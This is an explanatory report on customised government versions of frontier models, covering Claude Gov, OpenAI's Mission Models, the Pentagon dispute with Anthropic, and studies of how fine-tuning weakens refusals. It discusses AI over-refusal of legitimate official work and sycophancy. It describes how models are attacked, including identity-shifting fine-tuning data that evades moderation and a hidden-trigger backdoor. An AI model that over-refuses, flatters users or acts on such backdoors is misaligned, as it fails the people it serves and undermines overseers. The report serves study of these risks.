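# Keeping alignment properties intact in customised government versions of frontier models

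## What is a customised government version of a frontier model?

A customised government version of a frontier model is a commercial AI model altered for official use. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The alteration may be slight, such as a contract that permits intelligence work the ordinary terms forbid, or it may involve retraining the model so that it stops refusing questions about classified material. Anthropic's Claude Gov and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil are two such versions supplied to US agencies.

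Governments want these versions because commercial models decline many requests about weapons, violence and terrorism, and some officials need to ask about those subjects. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that safety training often works against a military mission, since soldiers may need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have an interest in the argument, but the complaint is easy to believe. Declining a request that is legitimate for the user who makes it is usually called over-refusal.

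It is difficult to remove only the unwanted refusals because the training that produces them also produces the wanted ones, along with much of the model's other good conduct.

### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, and whatever a model knows or tends to do depends on them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output.

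The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the developer trains a network on an enormous quantity of text to predict how text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Researchers call the resulting model a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it completes text but does not follow instructions, and that it reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse. A base model is different from the *base version* of a government model, which is the finished commercial model that the developer customises.

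Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Developers include examples of harmful requests being refused. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly describe the aim as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest.

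The developer shows the model examples of refusals and rewards it for refusing until refusal becomes likely. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a rule written into the network, such as "do not explain nerve agents", and more training can shift it again.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it knows or how it behaves. A government version made this way has had at least one more round of fine-tuning than the public model. There are two main ways to fine-tune a model.

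Full fine-tuning updates every weight. AWS's *FFT*, a page of guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends it for large changes of subject when the client has plenty of good data. The page warns that training on a small dataset risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses what it learned earlier.

The cheaper way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula:

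W′ = W + γBA

Here W is one of the model's many tables of weights, with m rows and n columns, and it stays frozen. B is a table of m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is small. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from exactly the original model, then changes only A and B. Full fine-tuning adjusts mn numbers in each table, while LoRA adjusts mr + rn (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning adjusts. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the method assumes that the changes a new task requires are simple enough to fit this compressed form.

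The small addition is called an adapter, and it is easy to move. One server can keep a single copy of the original model in memory alongside many adapters, so two clients could share that copy and get different behaviour. If the operator keeps the adapter separate, removing it restores the original model. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, so the original is lost unless someone kept a copy.

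A small adapter doesn't necessarily make a small change in behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one reinforcement learning experiment, LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the input and output layers identical to the original. But Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned just as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets common in post-training, and that for reinforcement learning even a rank of 1 was enough. Since models learn to refuse requests in post-training, an adapter presumably has enough capacity to undo those refusals.

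### Four layers between a request and an answer

A model's weights are only part of the system people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combine models with an interface, filters, web access and other parts. Four layers shape a system's behaviour, and a client can ask for changes to any of them.

**Training** is the layer described so far, and its effects sit in the weights.

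**Instructions** are text that the deployer places ahead of the user's question, such as a statement that every user on this network is a cleared analyst. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats this kind of prompting as an alignment method in its own right, applied when the model is used. Rewriting the instructions takes minutes and doesn't change the weights.

**The safety stack** consists of the classifiers, filters and monitors that run around the model. A classifier here is a program, often a smaller model, that sorts text into harmful and harmless. It can check the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. The expression comes from the industry: OpenAI uses it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), where the company lists the stack separately from its contract terms. (The US Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of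 War since September 2025.)

**The usage policy** is the part of the contract that sets out what the client may use the model for. It does not change the model itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the policy covering Anthropic's defence work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the defence department used the model.

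Someone who gets no answer often cannot tell which layer is responsible. FitzGerald and colleagues count blank replies separately from refusals for this reason. Blanks probably come from filters, which are much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour. The layers can also conflict, as when a new contract permits an agency to do something that the weights still make the model refuse.

### Four routes to a government version

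The routes differ in who can alter each layer.

| Route | Weights | Instructions | Safety stack | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser terms on an unchanged model | Developer | Client, within the terms | Developer | Developer and client, by contract |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Developer | Client and developer | Developer, while it hosts the model | Developer and client, by contract |
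| Fine-tuning by the client or a contractor | Client or contractor | Client or contractor | Whoever hosts the model | Developer, by contract or licence |
| Weights handed over for a closed network | Developer, by supplying a new model; operator, if it can and may retrain | Network's operator | Network's operator | Developer and client, by contract |

The smallest change a developer can make is to loosen the terms of use. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, while all other restrictions, including those on disinformation campaigns and weapons, stay in force. The company's general *Usage Policy* now allows contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate.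 A developer can also relax its filters for an approved client, which, like changing the terms, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

When the developer does the fine-tuning, the client says what it wants and receives a finished product. Only the developer knows how it trained the base version, and it can run the same tests on both versions. Anthropic says that it built its government models on feedback from national security customers and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". OpenAI has offered custom national security models on a limited basis.

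A client or its contractor can fine-tune a model in two ways. In the first, the client sends its examples to a service run by the developer or a cloud company. The weights never leave that company's machines, and the host can at least inspect the training data and test the resulting model. In the second, a contractor downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and trains it on its own computers. EdgeRunner AI made its military models this way, from open models by OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The original developer has no part in this work, may never learn of it, and cannot recall the published weights.

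Handing over weights for use on a closed network is less drastic than publishing them, because a contract still binds the recipient, but the developer loses much the same technical control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down its models once they run on the department's systems. A model deployed this way does not change by itself, and the developer cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, the developer has to train a replacement, which the client then tests and installs. Whether the operator can retrain the weights depends on the contract and on the form in which the weights arrive.

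However, a developer may still have access to a classified network. OpenAI describes a classified cloud deployment in which it continues to run and update the classifiers, and contrasts this with "edge" deployment, where the model runs on a device in the field. A developer can also combine the routes by fine-tuning a model, loosening its terms of use and then handing it over.

### Refusal, honesty and oversight

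"Alignment" covers so many properties that the question of whether it survives customisation is too vague to test. Three of these properties matter most for government use.

**Refusal** is the model's disposition to decline harmful requests. This is difficult because harm depends on who is asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. The answer would help both a defender and an attacker, and the model has only the text it is given to tell which one is asking.

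**Honesty** means that the model does not assert what it has reason to think is false, and admits what it does not know. An honest model can still be wrong. The most common failure of honesty is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which ordinary post-training can cause. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models trained on people's subjective judgments can encourage a model to agree with its user regardless of the truth. For an analyst who wants a draft assessment checked, false agreement may do more damage than a refusal because it is harder to notice.

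**Oversight hooks** let people see what a deployed model is doing and check, correct or stop it. They include logs, classifiers and the power to withdraw the model. Readable reasoning is also a hook, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of a harmful plan. Most hooks are part of the system around the model, so they can be lost when the model moves to another network, even if its weights stay the same. Readable reasoning, however, depends on training, so fine-tuning could damage it.

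### Intended and unintended change

Suppose an analyst with the right clearance asks for a summary of a classified report on a foreign weapon. The base version refuses because the report is full of technical detail about the weapon. The client has the model fine-tuned, and now it writes the summary. That change is intended and isn't a loss of safety. But the fine-tuned model might also help a stranger who wants to build the weapon, which nobody asked for. Both changes may come from a single training run, and a tester who checks only whether the model refuses less than before won't be able to distinguish them.

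The distinction works differently for the other properties. Clients have little reason to want a model that misleads its own users, so a loss of honesty is nearly always unintended. An agency might want help deceiving an adversary, but a model can draft a false story while being truthful with the person who asked for it. The loss of oversight hooks is often deliberate. For example, an agency that handles secrets may insist that the developer see no logs. This is still a loss of oversight, and someone other than the developer then has to monitor the model.

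The refusal rate is the share of a set of test requests that the model declines. FitzGerald and colleagues measure it in two steps. Their software first searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds one, a second model decides whether the reply is a true refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacks the information. When they had the second model judge every reply without this search, it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered its own safety training.

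To interpret a refusal rate, a reader needs to know which requests were tested. The client wants a low rate on legitimate requests from cleared users, where it measures over-refusal, but a low rate is a failure on requests that nobody should get help with. For harmful requests, researchers more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. An attack can be a plain request or one that the tester has disguised to get past the safeguards. To find both kinds of change in the weapons example, a tester would have to run both sets of requests before and after the fine-tuning.

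The ASR also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. One comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts successes within ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, the same model would have an ASR of 10 per cent when measured over one attempt and about 65 per cent over ten.

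## What is known about the government versions now in use?

Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from two American lawsuits. In one, Anthropic sued the US government in March 2026 for blacklisting the company, and both sides had to describe Claude Gov to judges. In the other, The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of military AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted, which it reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Neither lawsuit was about whether the models are safe, so the documents contain a good deal about contract terms but very little about how the models behave. They also cover only the United States. Other governments may well use altered models of their own, but outsiders would struggle to find out without a similar lawsuit.

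### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, but the Department of Defense first used it in March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the announcement, a short sales page, Anthropic advertised fewer refusals, a better command of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and a better grasp of intelligence documents and cybersecurity data. The company also wrote that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but it gave no scores. Two models can take the same tests and score differently, and a model trained to refuse less should score differently on at least some of them.

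Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so the weights differ from those of the commercial model, and the change is not only in the contract. Anthropic also told the court that Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse" certain requests that its rules forbid to civilian users, and gave handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis as examples. These go further than the company's 2025 announcement, which covered only classified information, because a question about a military operation need not involve anything secret. Anthropic may have retrained the models in between, or it may only have described them more fully.

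It seems safe to accept that Claude Gov is a fine-tuned model that refuses some national security requests less often than its base version does. Anthropic's March 2026 complaint presents only one party's case, and the company had an obvious reason to show how far it had gone to accommodate the military. But misstating facts to a federal court is risky, and the basic claim matches what Anthropic had advertised nine months earlier.

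The documents don't establish where that class ends. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling on the blacklisting, the D.C. Circuit judges noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but they were writing about Claude in general. Claude Gov may well keep those refusals, and it would be surprising if Anthropic had meant to remove them. But that is a guess about Anthropic's intentions, and the refusals could have changed unintentionally.

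The terms of use are better documented. The exceptions that Anthropic first published for government customers covered little beyond foreign intelligence analysis. The California court found that by January 2026 the policy for the Department's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans remained in place throughout. The judge treated these facts as undisputed, which makes them fairly solid. However, many of them rest on Anthropic's own statements, which the government chose not to contest, and nobody examined the model on the court's behalf.

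It is also unclear how many people were meant to have Claude Gov. In 2025 Anthropic offered it only to agencies working in classified environments. But according to the court's order, the company agreed that August to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of the federal government through the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. Anthropic's complaint described the same arrangement as covering its "services", so the judge may have used the product name loosely. If the order is accurate, congressional staff would be using a model that was tuned for cleared analysts and refuses less often.

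The best public example of over-refusal in government comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which did not have Claude Gov. In 2025 it was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The California court gave no examples of these prompts, but CDC staff ask about dangerous pathogens as part of their job, and developers train models to be careful with that subject. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government on a fix, and in emails to the Department that began in December 2025 it called the problem "almost resolved". The court did not describe the fix. Anthropic could have relaxed a filter, changed the terms or supplied a different model, and only a different model would have changed the weights the CDC was using.

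The two courts drew opposite conclusions from such refusals. The California judge found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it disliked how Anthropic handled them. The D.C. Circuit majority, who probably had the CDC partly in mind, wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing government tasks "on more than one occasion", and counted this as evidence of a national security risk. On either reading, the incident is weak evidence about customised models, because it shows only that the base version over-refuses for some official users.

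### OpenAI's "Mission Models"

The evidence on OpenAI is more explicit but much harder to trust. The Department released a contract version labelled P00003, which expands a prototype agreement from the summer of 2025 worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" on national security problems. The contract defines these as models that OpenAI has designed for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates".

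A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked, a Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon confirmed that the signed version was the one with the refusal clause.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the same lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested "stray voltage or wires crossing" in the handling of the request, promised a full account and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Department spokesperson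 said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

A mix-up is quite plausible, since a draft and a final text could easily carry the same version number. The government could easily clear this up by releasing the right document, which it had promised to do but had not done when The Intercept published its report. (The Intercept disclosed that it has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI.) Both denials concern only the words "minimal refusal rates", and a contract can require the same thing in other words. The version that OpenAI signed on 27 February, which extends the deal to classified networks, still has the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

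OpenAI itself says the Department proposed the clause, which is good evidence that the Department wanted a model of this kind. There is no good evidence that OpenAI accepted the wording, and these papers contain no good evidence about how any finished Mission Model behaves.

The wording would be troubling even as a draft, because it does not specify which requests the model should seldom refuse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal is "likely referring to little or no safeguards". The Department may instead have wanted few refusals of ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, so a targeting officer would have no use for it. But the published definition does not require the model to keep any refusals, so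 a developer could satisfy it on either reading, and weakening all refusals is probably easier than removing them for some subjects and preserving them for others.

### Gemini, Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil

Military staff can also use commercial AI through GenAI.mil, a Department platform with versions of Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. There is even less public evidence about these versions.

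Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed prototype agreements in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept found that all four contain the same language about "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The agreements also cleared the companies to receive sensitive material from the Department, which could include sets of benchmark questions drawn from military uses. A company could use such questions to test a model or to train it, and "refinement" might cover either. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

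By September 2026 the Department was deploying some altered models widely. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) refers to "early enterprise deployments of military-tuned frontier AI models". "Tuned" suggests fine-tuning, but people in the industry use the word loosely, and it might also describe a model that has only been told in its instructions that it is working for the armed forces. Product names are even less informative. "Grok for Government" could be a retrained model, or the commercial weights on a more secure server under a different contract.

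OpenAI's agreement of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents. However, it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which are the ones comparable to OpenAI's, so the absence doesn't show that they agreed to less oversight.

### The fight over "any lawful use"

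On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. His memorandum's passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic had been resisting the same demand since the autumn, when it began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It gave up most of its restrictions but would not drop the two bans.

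On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, which led to two court cases with different outcomes.

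Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

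Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This broader law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as, among other things, to "deny" its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on a little-known site that quotes the opinion at length, reports the judges as adding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company's motives were noble.

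That last point matters most to developers of government versions. If training a model to decline certain tasks can count as manipulating it to deny its function, then a refusal can help to get the developer excluded, even if the developer added it openly. Before excluding a developer, the head of the agency must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Even so, developers now have a commercial reason to leave fewer refusals in military models, which no court ruling has offset.

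Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the statute too broadly. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and took it to mean deliberate subversion and deceit, not honest enforcement of a contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic took up this argument in its request for a rehearing, telling the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

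On 13 October, the company asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

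On 11 September, two weeks before the appeal ruling, Vincent reported that the Department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October. The government version we know most about may therefore already have left the Department's classified networks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Judge Lin also blocked the president's wider ban, so other parts of the government could still be using that version. News reports from the spring said the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the blacklisting was in force.

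### Who should set the limits?

The Department holds that elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the Department's side in the appeal, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the supplier of a mission-critical system creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of it. The appeal court's majority agreed, holding that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

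Two episodes gave the argument some force. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A military official would understandably object to that. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The D.C. Circuit majority thought this left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The California court was not persuaded, because the government's evidence did not show what the executive had objected to, if anything, and Amodei had assured the Department before the blacklisting that the company had no complaint.

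Anthropic defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability, saying that it had neither trained nor tested Claude to fight without human oversight and did not believe the model could do so responsibly. It defended the ban on mass surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that nobody imagined when Congress wrote the current laws, so "lawful" is too weak a standard. It added that the Department could buy from another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

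The first argument is the better one for a developer to make, because the developer knows a lot about how its model fails and a buyer who doubts the warning can test the model. The second is in effect an argument that the law is out of date, and a company has no special standing to decide that for everyone, though it can decline to sell. Neither argument justifies calling Anthropic a saboteur, but the Department wasn't necessarily unreasonable to ask for a supplier with fewer conditions.

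Both sides also tended to confuse the usage policy with the model's training. The two bans were only contract terms, but the majority in Washington focused on training, through which Anthropic also teaches Claude a "constitution" of general principles such as respect for privacy. Accepting "any lawful use" would have changed the contract but not the training, so the model could still have declined a lawful order. A department that wanted the freedom in practice that it was demanding in the contract would also have to ask for different weights, and the Mission Models clause looks like an attempt to do that.

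### The missing safety results

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what they found. A useful card for a government version would give results for both legitimate and harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning.

The public descriptions of Claude Gov include no test results. Anthropic did not link to a system card in its announcement, and it gave no figures when it mentioned "rigorous safety testing" of the models in its complaint. The Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. The California court outlined this process but reported no scores. OpenAI's results may be in the passage on testing and refining Mission Models that the government blacked out.

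Secrecy is partly justified. A list of harmful requests that a military model will answer would be valuable to a thief or a foreign service, and the client's own test questions may be classified. But a statement that Claude Gov refuses to help with nerve agents as often as the commercial Claude does would probably be much less useful to an enemy.

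## Does refusal behaviour survive further fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model often weakens its refusals, even when nobody intends it to. The developers of Claude Gov and similar versions have published no before-and-after results, so the evidence comes from researchers who fine-tune other models, mostly small open-weight ones, and count the harmful requests the models answer before and after. How much refusals weaken depends heavily on the training data and on how much of the model the training can change.

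### Three kinds of training data

Most later work builds on experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B directly. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The attack success rates (ASRs) below count only answers graded 5, so they leave out partial help.

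| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The openly harmful data paired dangerous requests with answers that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8 per cent and cost less than 20 US cents. OpenAI's screening of training data did not block the fine-tuning.

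The identity-shifting data contained no harmful content. Its ten conversations taught the model to describe itself as an assistant that always obeys, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them. A developer or cloud company that hosts fine-tuning may therefore miss such abuse if it relies on reading the client's data.

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. These runs did not involve an attack, and the rise was much smaller. But a model that gives the worst grade of answer to nearly one in three harmful requests clearly behaves differently from the one the developer tested. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others in all the benign runs, so a tester who looks only at the average could miss a serious loss in one category.

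Qi's team also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. The attack success rate was 4.2 per cent without the trigger and 63.3 per cent with it. The model would probably pass an ordinary test before accreditation.

### Newer models, and a wider spread of results

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old, and developers have had three years to improve safety training. Newer models still lose refusal behaviour when fine-tuned, but the results vary much more.

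Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of runs in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using five harmless datasets and 1,600 examples per run. Most runs used LoRA adapters rather than full fine-tuning. They then tested each version on 288 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

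The style of the data mattered most. Alpaca weakened refusals by that margin in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Two narrower datasets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical questions), left the ASR of nearly every model within a few points of where it started. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised the ASR by 23 to 35 points. In a typical example, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but after fine-tuning on Alpaca it began a numbered plan.

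Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found larger losses from far less data. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. They also gave two versions of the model extra safety training, which brought the ASR down to zero. After fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, those versions complied with 85.7 and 59.6 per cent of harmful requests, so a perfect score before customisation is evidently a poor guide to the score afterwards.

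The table compares results for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The ranges cover three runs that differed only in random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples.

| Study | New training data | Method | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 from Alpaca | LoRA | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 from GSM8K | LoRA | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 from MedQA | LoRA | 0.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
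| Guo and colleagues | 100 from Alpaca | Full | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 from Alpaca | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 from Alpaca | LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |

LoRA protected the model at 100 examples but not at 5,000, so a small adapter does have enough capacity to undo refusals.

Full fine-tuning in these runs also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 per cent after 5,000, which is little better than guessing among four answers. A client would notice that the model had become useless and reject it, so the highest ASRs probably exceed those of a model a competent contractor would deliver. The LoRA version is more worrying because it still scored 65.3 per cent on MMLU after 5,000 examples, so a client who checked only its capability would have seen little wrong with it.

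Studies also disagree about the effect of the same training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, where Cao and colleagues found none. Its researchers were testing a method for preventing such losses, so they had a reason to choose settings that made the losses visible. But different training settings could explain the difference in results without any bias.

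Some of the variation comes from the random seed used in training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five seeds. Refusals weakened every time. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced models that answered between 73 and 82 per cent of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, changing the seed typically moved the attack success rate by 5 points, and once by 26. Test results therefore don't carry over when a contractor retrains a model, even on exactly the same data.

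The attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. When Fraser and colleagues scored replies to requests for hate speech, one model's replies were clearly more toxic after fine-tuning, while the other's changed much less even though it complied more often.

### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

Alpaca and school maths are very different from intelligence work. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to what a government client wants, because they trained models to answer harmless requests that the models tended to refuse. Each request came with an ordinary, helpful answer, and a content filter flagged none of the 1,000 training examples.

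This training still weakened refusals in three small models. A judge scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help), and the models averaged between 2.08 and 2.82. The same models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples, and around 4.6 or 4.7 after training on openly harmful ones.

The researchers then built four datasets of 100 examples. All four used the same answers and differed only in how strongly the requests provoked a refusal before training.

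| Training requests the model refused at first | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Their explanation is that each example replaces a refusal with an answer, and the model generalises to answering requests that really are harmful. This is a problem for anyone building a military or intelligence model, because the obvious way to reduce over-refusal is to train the model to answer legitimate requests that the base version refuses. That training has the same form as the training that did the damage here.

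The scores cannot be applied directly to Claude Gov. The researchers reworded requests to provoke refusals, used models of at most 8 billion weights, and ran the four-dataset comparison with a single seed. The change also does not always spread beyond the training requests. When those requests shared an obvious surface feature, the model seems to have learned a narrow rule about that feature instead. Two datasets that the model had refused at similar rates, 94 and 91 per cent, led to ASRs of 5 and 69 per cent. Classified requests might share such features, but a client would have to test whether they confine the change.

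The low scores after ordinary Alpaca training are hard to reconcile with the damage that Cao and colleagues found, especially as the two teams used some of the same harmful requests. Wang and colleagues used a cleaned copy of Alpaca, different training settings and a different judge, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

### The first-token explanation

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

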